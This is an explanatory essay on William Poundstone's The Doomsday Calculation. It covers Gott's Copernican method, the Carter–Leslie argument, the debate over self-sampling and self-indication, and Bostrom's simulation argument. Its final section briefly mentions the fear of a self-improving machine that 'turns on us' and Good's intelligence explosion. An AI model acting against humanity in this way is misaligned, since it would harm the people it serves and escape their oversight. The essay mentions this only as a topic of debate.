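# William Poundstone's The Doomsday Calculation (2019)

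## What does the book claim, and where does its figure of 760 years come from?

*The Doomsday Calculation* (2019) is a popular science book by William Poundstone, an American writer who studied physics at MIT and has written more than a dozen books, several of them on puzzles, paradoxes and game theory. It is about the doomsday argument, which claims that our position among all humans who will ever live is evidence that humanity will not last very long. Little, Brown Spark published the book in the United States on 4 June 2019. Oneworld published it in Britain two days later as *How to Predict Everything*, which was also the title of Ferris's (1999) *New Yorker* profile of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, one of the argument's inventors. Leon (2020), in a review for the bookseller NHBS, says the first half covers the argument and the dispute around it. In the second half, Poundstone applies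 the same kind of reasoning to extraterrestrial life, the multiverse, computer simulation and artificial intelligence. The book also discusses investing, and includes a finding by Hendrik Bessembinder of Arizona State University that the median stock on three American exchanges, from 1926 to 2015, lasted barely seven years. This doesn't show up in share indexes because they drop companies that stop doing well.

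In an FAQ on his website, Poundstone writes that he first thought the argument "completely nuts", a paradox with a conclusion so absurd that it had to contain an error. He now finds no error in Gott's version and holds that, given its modest assumptions, its predictions are valid statements of probability. His usual example is a 50% chance that humans will become extinct within the next 760 years. He does not find that especially shocking, since anyone who thinks hard about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may feel that even odds of surviving another 760 years are pretty good. Late in the book, he remarks that people often react to the number with relief, because 760 years is well beyond the lifetimes of everyone they know and of their great-grandchildren.

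The figure of 760 years is calculated from a count of past births, a current birth rate and an assumption about where in human history we should expect to find ourselves. It doesn't include an estimate of any particular danger.

### Bayes' theorem and the random human

Gott, the physicists Brandon Carter and Holger Bech Nielsen, and the philosopher John Leslie each put forward a version of the doomsday argument in the last decades of the twentieth century. All the versions fit into the framework of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The theorem carries the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British clergyman whose manuscript on it came to light only after his death in 1761. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

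P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of H before the evidence comes in is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior.

Medical screening shows how the rule works. Suppose that 1% of women who go for a mammogram have breast cancer, and that the test detects 90% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 99 also test positive. Only 9 of the 108 positive results come from women with cancer, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having the disease, up from 1% before the test. Cancer is still unlikely because it was rare to begin with.

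The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a healthy one (90% versus 10%), so the odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, applies the theorem to an example closer to the doomsday argument, adapted from Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, draw a ball and get number 7. A 7 comes out of the small urn one time in 10 and out of the large urn one time in 1,000, so drawing such a low number raises the odds that you have the small urn from even to 100 to 1.

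In the doomsday argument, people take the place of the balls. A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all human births. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* implies a rank of roughly 117 billion for people alive today. The small urn stands for a future in which humanity dies out after, say, another hundred billion births, and the large urn for one in which people spread through the galaxy and trillions more are born. If a birth rank works like the number on a ball, our rank is evidence for the short future.

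That "if" needs a premise, since we weren't actually drawn at random. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the premise the self-sampling assumption, and in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, he identifies it as the step responsible for the surprising conclusion. The assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist, past, present and future. The group of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw is your reference class. Poundstone's is the human species. Choosing a different class can change the answer. Including Neanderthals, for instance, would raise our birth rank and lengthen the forecast.

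### Gott's Copernican method

Gott approached the problem differently. In the summer of 1969, having just graduated from Harvard, he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, while on holiday in Europe. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, an article for *New Scientist*, recalls that he knew little about East–West relations but could see nothing special about the timing of his visit, since he had not come to watch the wall go up or come down. So there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. If he was at the start of that half, three quarters of the wall's life remained, or 24 years; if he was at the end, a quarter remained, or two years and eight months. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the wall's remaining life would fall between those two figures. It came down in November 1989, 20 years later.

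Gott published the general rule in *Nature* on 27 May 1993, under the title "Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects". The principle is named after Copernicus, whose model moved the Earth from the centre of the universe. Astronomers have since generalised his idea into a presumption that our location is not special, and Gott extended this to our moment in time.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let *f* be the fraction of a thing's total lifetime that has already gone by when you happen to observe it. If your moment is unremarkable, *f* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Past and future then stand in the ratio *f* to 1 − *f*, so

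future = past × (1 − *f*) / *f*

At *f* = 1/2, the future is as long as the past. This is the median forecast, because *f* is as likely to fall below one half as above it. A 95% range leaves out 2.5% at each end, so it runs from *f* = 0.025, where the future is 0.975/0.025 = 39 times the past, to *f* = 0.975, where it is 1/39 of the past. The Berlin range uses *f* = 1/4 and *f* = 3/4, which give three times the past and one third of it. More generally, the chance that the future exceeds *Y* times the past is 1/(1 + *Y*). This probability falls so slowly as *Y* grows that the average of the distribution is infinite, so the median is the only sensible single number to quote.

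Gott's calculation does not state a prior, but he uses a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys to show how it fits into Bayes' theorem. A traveller changing trains in an unknown town sees a tram numbered 100 and wants to estimate how many trams the town has. Jeffreys gave each possible total *n* a prior weight proportional to 1/*n*, so a total between 100 and 200 gets as much weight as one between a million and two million. If *n* is at least 100, the chance of meeting tram 100 is also 1/*n*. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/*n*², and summing this gives a probability of 100/*N* that the town has *N* trams or more. There is therefore a 50% chance of 200 or more, the same result as the Copernican method gives. Gott's rule is thus Bayes' theorem with a very vague prior, which requires no knowledge of trams. Carter and Leslie instead start from existing estimates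 of humanity's prospects and revise them, which is why philosophers treat the Carter–Leslie argument as a separate version.

### How well the rule has done

Gott's prediction about the Berlin Wall made his method famous, but this single success is weak evidence for the method because Gott had given the prediction a 50% chance of being right.

Broadway shows were a better test. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Gott looked up all 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway, called the theatres to ask how long each had been open, and later noted when they closed. Gott reports that 40 had closed by 2007, all within their 95% ranges. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765, nearly 32 times its past run and near the upper limit of 39. *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another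 2,663.

The rule's ranges are so wide that it is easy for it to be right in any single case. For *Cats*, it allowed anything between 100 days and about 415 years. A larger sample with some failures in it is more useful for checking whether the rule is right as often as its percentage implies. Gott has such a sample, the 313 heads of state and government in office on the same day in 1993. By July 2003, 312 of these cases were settled, assuming that nobody rules past the age of 100. The rule was right in 295 and wrong in 17, a success rate of 94.55%.

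That is good evidence that the percentages hold for a large batch of things, old and new, observed on an arbitrary date. It does not make the rule the best forecast for any one of them, and Gott does not claim that it does. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the Copernican range for his remaining time in office was 3 to 4,953 days. Using the record of earlier presidents narrowed it to 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional term limit and the odds of re-election, death and resignation gave 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later. Gott also excludes cases where the observer's timing is clearly special. For example, a wedding guest should not use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see it begin.

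Gott uses this method on humanity because, he says, nothing better exists, as we have no records of how long other intelligent species last. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the 95% range for its future runs from 5,100 years to 7.8 million. Gott notes that the implied total lifetime, between 205,000 years and 8 million, is in line with other species: *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the average mammal species lasts about 2 million. The median estimate is another 200,000 years, which doesn't suggest that extinction is near.

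### From years to births

Poundstone's 760 years come out of the same rule with one change. He measures the past in human lives rather than in years.

The change follows from self-sampling. Counting in years treats the present as a random moment in the species' lifespan, but the observers are people, and they have not been born at a steady rate. BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct* quotes Poundstone's explanation that a random human is far more likely to live at a time when many humans are alive, such as now, and that the easiest way to allow for this is to measure time in lives. He asks the reader to imagine a list of every person who will ever have lived, in order of birth. Half of them are in the first half of the list, however long it turns out to be. Bostrom makes the same correction with what he calls a population clock, which advances one unit at each birth.

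In *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, an article for Vox, Poundstone (2019) puts the number of past births at about 100 billion, so the median forecast is another 100 billion births. At the current rate of about 130 million a year, those would take 769 years (100 billion ÷ 130 million), which he gives as about 760.

The same rule yields 200,000 years when applied to calendar time and 760 when applied to births, entirely because of population growth. Over the whole life of the species, 100 billion births in 200,000 years works out at an average of 500,000 a year. The present rate is 260 times that, so another 100 billion births will take 200,000 divided by 260, or 769, years. PRB estimates that about 62 billion of the 117 billion births so far, more than half, fall after the year 1, in roughly the last hundredth of our history.

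Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses more recent inputs, 117 billion past births and 132 million a year, which raise the median to about 890 years. Hardly any of the increase comes from births since 2019, because only around a billion people have been born since then. Most of it reflects a higher estimate of how many people lived before. PRB calls its estimate part science and part art, because there are no demographic data for more than 99% of the human past. Bostrom's chapter, written some two decades earlier, uses 60 billion past births, which would cut the median to about 455 years at the same birth rate.

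| What is counted | Past so far | Median future | 50% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years (Gott) | 200,000 years | 200,000 years | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
| Births, at 130 million a year (Poundstone) | 100 billion | 769 years | 256 to 2,308 years | 20 to 30,000 years |
| Births, at 132 million a year (Scientific American) | 117 billion | 886 years | 295 to 2,659 years | 23 to 34,600 years |
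| Births, at 132 million a year (Bostrom's count) | 60 billion | 455 years | 152 to 1,364 years | 12 to 17,700 years |

The table also clears up a confusion in the press, which sometimes gives Gott's own forecast as 12 to 18,000 years, as BroBible does. That range appears to be based on the number of human births, while the range of 5,100 to 7.8 million years is based on calendar time.

The figure of 760 years is a median, and the spread around it is very wide. On Poundstone's inputs, there is about an 11% chance that the last human birth comes within a century and a 9% chance that humanity lasts more than 7,600 years. The same method gives different figures for different cut-offs. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* calculates an upper limit with 95% certainty, gets a maximum of 2.34 trillion humans in all, and converts that into 17,100 more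 years. This is consistent with Poundstone's median because it is a limit that humanity has only a 5% chance of outlasting.

The conversion into years also assumes a constant birth rate, but only for convenience, since the method itself yields a number of births. The same 100 billion births would take about 1,540 years if births fell to 65 million a year and stayed there, or about 385 years if they doubled to 260 million. Bostrom points out that a drastically smaller population, or much longer individual lives, would make the forecast compatible with survival for millions of years. Poundstone accepts that a sharp drop in the birth rate could postpone doomsday, a point he credits to Nielsen. He takes little comfort from it, because one way to get such a drop is a global catastrophe that leaves only a handful of survivors.

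## Does the doomsday argument survive its critics?

The Carter–Leslie argument revises an existing estimate of humanity's prospects in the light of our birth rank. *The Doomsday Argument* illustrates this with just two possible totals: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion. Suppose that the prior for the smaller total is 10%. Our birth rank is around 100 billion, which is possible on either total. If we are equally likely to have any rank, the chance of having this particular one is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. The evidence therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000:

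prior odds of 1 to 9 × 1,000 = posterior odds of 1,000 to 9

That is a probability of 1,000/1,009, or about 99%. The exact rank doesn't matter, because any rank below 200 billion gives the same factor, but the result depends heavily on the prior. A prior of one in 1,000 for the smaller total would rise to 50%, and a prior of one in a million would rise to only 0.1%. Leslie therefore says that the argument only shifts probabilities and doesn't prove that the end is near. He also thinks we can improve our prospects, since disarmament or an asteroid warning system would lower the prior.

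Gott's Copernican method has no step at which to enter such an estimate. Its hidden prior is the one from the tram puzzle, proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is now the total number of humans. For a birth rank of *n*, as Lacki shows in *The Noonday Argument* (2021), this prior leads to

P(*N* > *kn*) = 1/*k*

When *k* = 2, there is a 50% chance that the total exceeds twice our rank. Twice our rank is therefore Gott's median estimate of the total, and the 760 years comes from it. The chance that the total exceeds 200 trillion, which is 2,000 times our rank, is 1 in 2,000. So Gott's method is the Carter–Leslie argument with one particular prior.

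Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it ignores what else we know. If you belong to a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you shouldn't use the monument's age to predict how long it will last. We also know a lot that bears on human survival, so Bostrom thinks the same objection applies to predicting how long humanity will last.

### Caves and the dogs

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, turned this objection into a bet. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) describes how he emailed his department in late 1999 to ask about pet dogs and compiled a notarised list of 24, with their names, breeds and dates of birth. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its current age. Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not. He offered odds of 2 to 1, so Gott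 would collect $2,000 for every dog that reached twice its age and pay $1,000 for every dog that didn't. By his own rule, Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average, with only an 11% chance of losing money overall.

Gott refused. "I don't do bets," he told Physics World (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). He also objected that the bet was biased, because his rule applies to a dog picked at random from the list. He expected his 95% ranges to prove right for about 95% of the 24 dogs once all had died. Caves replied that by refusing the bet, Gott had conceded that the rule was not universal. Caves later reported in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that he had checked with the owners and all six dogs were dead. None could have reached twice its age before December 2009, so he would have won all six bets and $6,000.

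Gott was right about the full list, since roughly half of a mixed group of dogs are in the first half of their lives at any moment, and you can say so without knowing anything about dogs. But this applies only to a dog whose age you haven't looked up. Once you learn that a dog is twelve, Caves argues, you should rule out lifespans shorter than twelve years and otherwise keep your earlier expectations about how long dogs live. His other examples work the same way. If you wander into a stranger's 50th birthday party, Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and one chance in three of living past 150.

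Gott's successes with Broadway shows and heads of government involved whole batches, like the 24 dogs. Humanity is a single case whose age we know. Caves accepts that Gott's rule is the best available for a single case when we know nothing about how long such things last, but he and Gott disagree about which cases qualify. Gott told Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, that the lifespan of an intelligent species does, because our prior information is weak. Caves thinks that our survival depends on environmental change, technology and our decisions, and that a universal formula can't replace studying them. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend Gott's idea. They find faults in the details of his argument but agree that in many circumstances a greater age makes a longer future more likely.

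### Is existing at all a piece of evidence?

The dogs pose no problem for the Carter–Leslie argument, because its prior includes what we know about lifespans. Its weak point is the self-sampling assumption. Mark Greenberg, reviewing Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, objected that nobody drew us from an urn. If balls 11 to 100 were too heavy to come up, drawing number 3 would give you no evidence about whether the urn held 10 balls or 100. Hanson (1998) grants in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* that, all else equal, you shouldn't assume you are unusual, but still finds the argument unpersuasive.

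Bostrom's *FAQ* on the argument, written from a believer's point of view, quotes Leslie's answer. A plan calls for rearing three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You are one of them, a woman, and you don't know the dates. If everyone bets that the larger group is of their own sex, 5,000 people win and three lose, so you should bet that it is female. This is a good reason to treat yourself as a random member of a group that exists. But in Leslie's story 5,003 people exist whichever sex is the larger group. The doomsday argument compares futures with different numbers of people, and Leslie's critics have a stronger reply there.

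Dennis Dieks, a Dutch philosopher of physics, first made this objection in 1992, and the cosmologist Ken Olum developed it. The more people who ever live, the more chances there are for you to be one of them, so your existence is already evidence for a large total. Bostrom named this idea the self-indication assumption. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) shows that it exactly cancels the doomsday shift. In the worked case, the prior odds for the smaller total are 1 to 9. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so existing at all changes the odds to 1 to 9,000. Our birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which returns the odds to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

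Olum defends the assumption with a thought experiment. Someone tosses a coin and fills ten numbered rooms with one person each if it lands heads, or a thousand rooms if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten. If the experimenter chose the occupants at random from a huge pool of volunteers, being chosen is strong evidence for tails, but your low room number cancels it, so you should put heads at 50%. If the experimenter guaranteed you a place, your presence isn't evidence either way, and the low number makes heads 99% likely. The doomsday argument works only if being born is like having a guaranteed place. Olum thinks it is more like the random draw, because everyone in the rooms can then reason the same way. The experimenter couldn't have guaranteed places to all thousand people, since only ten would get rooms if the coin landed heads.

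Olum adds that, without self-indication, people could seem to influence chance events by making plans. Suppose that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and that humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if it does. An explosion would then lead to a vastly larger population, making us extraordinarily early among humans, so by doomsday reasoning the star will probably not explode. Olum finds this ridiculous. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković replies that it is strange but not contradictory, since nobody can use the link to undo the event that gave rise to it. He regards self-indication as an ad hoc way to escape an unwelcome conclusion.

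Bostrom's main objection to the self-indication assumption is the case of the presumptuous philosopher, which *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* discusses alongside the doomsday argument. In this case, physicists in 2100 have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates they consider equally plausible. On one theory the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother. The self-indication assumption implies that the second theory is already a trillion times more likely merely because we exist, yet few people would cancel the experiment.

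Lacki finds both self-indication and the doomsday argument presumptuous. Self-indication seems to require us to start out believing that a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100, which nobody does. But a believer in the doomsday argument becomes just as certain of the opposite, and would have to dismiss even good evidence of a galaxy-wide civilisation as a hoax.

The same disagreement appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Poundstone also discusses. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" apply self-indication to moments of waking and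 say 1/3, because tails produces twice as many awakenings.

Now the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. This is like learning that we have an early birth rank. Heads corresponds to a short future and tails to a long one. The thirder's probability for heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the ordinary probability for a fair coin. The halfer who reasons by self-sampling goes from 1/2 to 2/3 and so, as in the doomsday argument, now thinks that the short future is more likely.

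Both positions look worse if tails leads to 1,000 awakenings. On waking, the thirder is 99.9% sure of tails. The halfer stays at 50% but becomes 99.9% sure of heads on learning that this is the first awakening. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* uses a case like this to argue that extreme confidence is no reason to prefer either side, since both lead to it. The objection to self-indication is therefore weaker than it looks, but self-indication may still be wrong. The jump from 10% to 99% depends on accepting self-sampling and rejecting self-indication, and no observation of the human past can settle that choice.

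### A version for both camps?

Fergus Simpson, a cosmologist at the University of Barcelona, thinks the choice can be avoided. In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) treats each civilisation in the universe as an urn of numbered balls. Self-indication favours a universe with many observers, but those observers could belong to a few huge civilisations or to a great many small ones. Among a million people, 10,000 have birth rank 20 if they live in civilisations of 100 each, but only ten do if they live in civilisations of 100,000 each. A low rank is therefore evidence that civilisations are small, however many observers there are in total.

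Simpson starts with a vague prior for how large civilisations grow and arrives at the same 1/*N*² posterior as Gott. From this he calculates a median of about 700 years left for humanity, a 13% chance that it will not survive this century, and a risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2100.

The result depends on fixing the number of people, as Simpson does, and letting the number of civilisations vary. Suppose instead that there are a thousand civilisations, all with at least 20 members. Then exactly a thousand people have rank 20, whether the civilisations are small or enormous, so under self-indication having that rank is not evidence for either size, and the doomsday shift disappears again. Simpson defends his choice by arguing that thinking uses energy, which limits how many observers a single civilisation can produce, while an infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilisations.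 But such a limit could still allow civilisations vastly larger than ours, so people who accept self-indication have little reason to adopt his figure.

### Who counts, and what about the first humans?

Self-sampling also needs a reference class, and it is hard to say who belongs in it. Olum imagines a coin toss that creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. The humans always get rooms 1 to 10, and you are one of them. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, such a low room number would be unlikely after tails, so heads is 99% likely. If they don't, your room number isn't evidence either way, and the probability of heads is 50%. So to work out how likely heads is, you would have to settle whether chimpanzees are capable of the right kind of thought, even though you know you aren't one. Under self-indication, the probability is 50% whether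 or not chimpanzees are in the class.

Bostrom's *FAQ* calls the right width of the reference class an unsolved problem. The width matters because "doomsday" strictly means the end of that class. If the class is narrow, doomsday could come when humans become something outside it, through evolution or the machines they build. If it is wide, doomsday means the extinction of all intelligent life.

Simpson doesn't think having several possible classes is a problem. He was born at about 56° north. The number of people born further south is a reasonable guide to the number born further north, whether he counts Scots, Britons, Europeans or everyone, and each count estimates the size of a different group. The mistake is to choose a boundary because it is close by. Few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but that is no reason to expect an imminent apocalypse, because some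 landmark is always recent. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the chimpanzee case unanswered, because there the boundary affects the probability of the same event.

A more familiar objection is that early humans could have used the same argument and would have been badly wrong. Proponents of the doomsday argument agree, because a 95% range is supposed to fail for 5% of people, and the earliest humans are among them. With about 118 billion births so far, Gott's range has already failed for the first 3 billion people. Bostrom's *FAQ* points out that if everyone who ever lives assumes they are in the middle 95% of births, 95% of them will be right. That answers the objection, but it gives no reason to think we are not in the other 5%.

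An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, calculates what ordinary farmers in the past would have predicted. It gives even odds of extinction by 219 BC for a Mesopotamian in 2000 BC, by 3210 for a Chinese rice grower in the year 180, and by 4220 for a European in 1200. It argues that such dates mostly wouldn't have seemed alarming at the time, although many medieval Christians expected the end much sooner.

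These three dates are not comparable because the first appears to use the births that actually followed, while the other two assume that the birth rate at the time would continue. The table shows both calculations for each year. The last column shows when the number of births doubles, using today's birth rate for future births.

| Year of forecast | Births so far | Births a year | Median date at that year's birth rate | When births actually double |
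|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 BC | 25 billion | 8.6 million | about AD 900 | 219 BC |
| AD 180 | 58.3 billion | 19.2 million | 3210 | about 2015 |
| 1200 | 81.6 billion | 27 million | 4220 | about 2370 |
| Today | 118 billion | 132 million | 2919 | 2919 |

The forecasts in years went wrong because the birth rate rose, and the figure of 760 years could likewise prove too high or too low if the rate changes. The method hasn't done badly at forecasting births. Humanity has now had 4.7 times as many births as it had had by 2000 BC, and under the rule the chance of reaching that many was 21%. But this is a weak test, because if a forecast of an early end had come true, nobody would be here to record it.

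### Where Poundstone comes down

Poundstone defends Gott's version of the argument, which Bostrom considers the weaker one. Poundstone also reports that Bostrom puts the chance of long-term survival at about three in four and sees no justification for a doomsday shift.

Poundstone doesn't treat his estimate of 760 years as fate. He writes that a long future may have to be earned by being wiser, kinder, more careful and luckier than we have ever been, and that the first rule of defying the odds is "to never deny the odds". This view fits the Carter–Leslie argument better than Gott's, because in the Carter–Leslie argument a successful effort to reduce the dangers lowers the prior for an early end and therefore the posterior too. Gott's formula uses only the past, and Bostrom complains that, taken literally, it leads to the absurd conclusion that nothing we do can improve our odds.

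## What does the book say about simulation, AI and human survival?

In the second half of the book, Poundstone moves from our place among all humans to our place among all minds like ours, some of which might exist only inside computers. He writes that the modern simulation hypothesis generally goes back to Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist and entrepreneur. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argued that our world might be a digital simulation, and that physicists could test the idea by looking for "pixelization" at subatomic scales. Poundstone notes that quite a few reviewers thought Wolfram had gone crazy.

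Bostrom's simulation argument, which he first drafted in May 2001, doesn't need such evidence from physics. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He estimates that simulating one brain takes roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that the mental lives of everyone in human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations in all. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second using designs that engineers already understand. It could therefore simulate all of human history in one second with a millionth of its capacity. The physical surroundings would add little computation, because the program could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when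 somebody looked.

Bostrom calls such a re-creation of human history an ancestor-simulation. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that known physics and available resources allow. The share of simulated people among all people with experiences like ours is then

f = f_P · f_I · N / (f_P · f_I · N + 1)

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman.
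- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations, or have members who want to and can afford it.
- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of these interested civilisations runs.

The formula comes from counting histories. For every real history there are, on average, f_P · f_I · N simulated ones. If real and simulated histories contain the same average number of people, that number cancels out, leaving a 1 in the denominator for the real history.

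If 1% of civilisations become posthuman, 1% of those run ancestor-simulations, and each of these runs a million, then f_P · f_I · N is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f is 100/101, or about 99%. With only 10,000 simulations each, f would be 50%. For f to be 1% with a million simulations each, only about one civilisation in 100 million could become posthuman and run ancestor-simulations. Bostrom expects N to be far larger than a million, so he concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

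The first alternative resembles the doomsday argument but sets no date. Humanity could stay near its present level for a very long time before dying out, or collapse into primitive societies that last indefinitely. The second requires advanced civilisations to be very similar, because a few rich enthusiasts could run enormous numbers of simulations. Every such civilisation would have to enforce a ban, or nearly everyone in it would have to lose interest. Bostrom does not claim that the third is true. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three.

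### From a share of minds to a probability

The formula gives the fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated, and Bostrom then turns that fraction into a probability that you are simulated. If the fraction is *x* and you have no information about which kind of person you are, he argues, you should give a probability of *x* to being simulated. He calls this a "bland indifference principle". He compares it to a stretch of DNA that a fraction *x* of the population carries and that has no noticeable effects. Until you take a test, you should put your chance of carrying it at *x*, even though everyone leads a different life.

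This is a restricted form of self-sampling. The doomsday argument needs the full version, which applies even though we know we live in the early twenty-first century. Someone can therefore accept the simulation argument and reject the doomsday argument. The website *The Simulation Argument*, where Bostrom collects the debate, lists one paper that does this.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson is willing to grant that simulated people will far outnumber humans, but he rejects the final step of Bostrom's argument. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), he imagines a woman who stubbed her toe last night while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about that argument. He calls someone a "suman" if they are either a human who had that experience or a simulated person who didn't. If over 90% of people are simulated, nearly as many are sumans, because almost no one else has had quite that experience.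 The woman doesn't know whether she is a suman, so indifference would make her confident both that she is one and that she is simulated. But she can't be both, because a simulated suman did not have the experience and she knows that she did.

Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, answers this challenge from invented categories by arguing that Weatherson has misread the principle. As Bostrom stated it in 2003, the principle applies only when you have no information that bears on the question. The woman's memory does bear on whether she is a suman, because anyone with that memory is a suman only if she is human. The same trick would also work against the DNA example, where *x*% still seems the right answer.

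Weatherson's remaining point is harder to dismiss. We may have no reason to think that our experiences are likelier in a real life than in a simulated one, but that doesn't give us a reason to think they are equally likely. He also suggests that a person who sees a dagger may have different evidence from a simulated person who seems to see one, even if neither can tell the difference. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas tentatively answers this worry about evidence, but warns against assuming that discovering many simulations would raise the odds that we are in one. Bostrom had thought that if we ran our own ancestor-simulations, we would have to conclude that we were simulated.

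### The fourth leg of the stool

Poundstone observes that Bostrom's three alternatives take for granted strong AI, the book's term for machine intelligence that matches the human mind. He suggests that "quadrilemma" might be a better name than "trilemma", with strong AI as "the fourth leg of the stool", though he adds that most people who follow the argument assume it.

The remark is fair. If computers can't have minds like ours, a civilisation could survive, become immensely powerful and want to re-create its ancestors, and there would still be no simulated people. None of the three alternatives covers that case. Bostrom states the assumption openly and says it is not entirely uncontroversial. But his argument requires conscious experience, not just intelligence. A program that behaves exactly like a person would not be enough unless it also had experiences, so the growing abilities of AI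 systems don't settle whether the assumption is true. One of the papers on Bostrom's website, *Innocence Lost*, argues that we may well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot be conscious.

### The singularity

The last part of the book is about AI, including the fear of a machine that improves itself and then turns on us. Poundstone connects AI with the doomsday argument through the idea of a singularity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Poundstone writes that the singularity "could be another name for doomsday" and calls it the ultimate "black swan", an event that nobody could predict from what came before.

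His quotation from Ulam leaves out the words "as we know them". Human affairs as we know them could end because everyone dies, but also because people go on living in a way we wouldn't recognise. The link with AI also came after the original remark. Vinge notes in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considers the creation of superhuman intelligence essential. Vinge quotes the British mathematician I. J. Good, who gave the classic argument in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual tasks could design a better machine than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

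A review on the blog Antick Musings, *The Doomsday Calculation by William Poundstone* (2023), praises the clarity of the AI section but finds its subject far-fetched. The reviewer calls language models "input-driven tools" that produce plausible text and are "not self-directed". The reviewer sees no path from them to a machine that makes plans for itself, only a bold assumption that it could happen. The reviewer also blames the Turing test, which treats a machine that can pass for human in conversation as if it could think, even though many things fool people.

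This described the chatbots of 2023 reasonably well, but by late 2026 it no longer fits. Companies now run language models as agents that break a goal into steps, use software tools, check the results and change course. These agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is an early form of the process Good described. So text generators did develop into systems that make and carry out plans. The objection now applies only to the later steps in the argument. People still set most of the goals, and an agent that plans well on someone's behalf may have no goals of its own. AI's help with research also doesn't show that progress will become explosive.

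### A date without a cause

Poundstone wrote in 2019 that the doomsday argument "doesn't tell what's going to kill us". His figure of 760 years would be the same whether AI were harmless or certain to kill everyone next year.

The Carter–Leslie argument includes such dangers in its prior, but it can't help to rank them. Taking our birth rank into account raises the odds of every kind of early extinction, relative to a long future, by about the same factor. If AI accounted for half of the risk of early extinction before this adjustment, it still accounts for half afterwards, so finding out how dangerous AI is requires studying AI itself.

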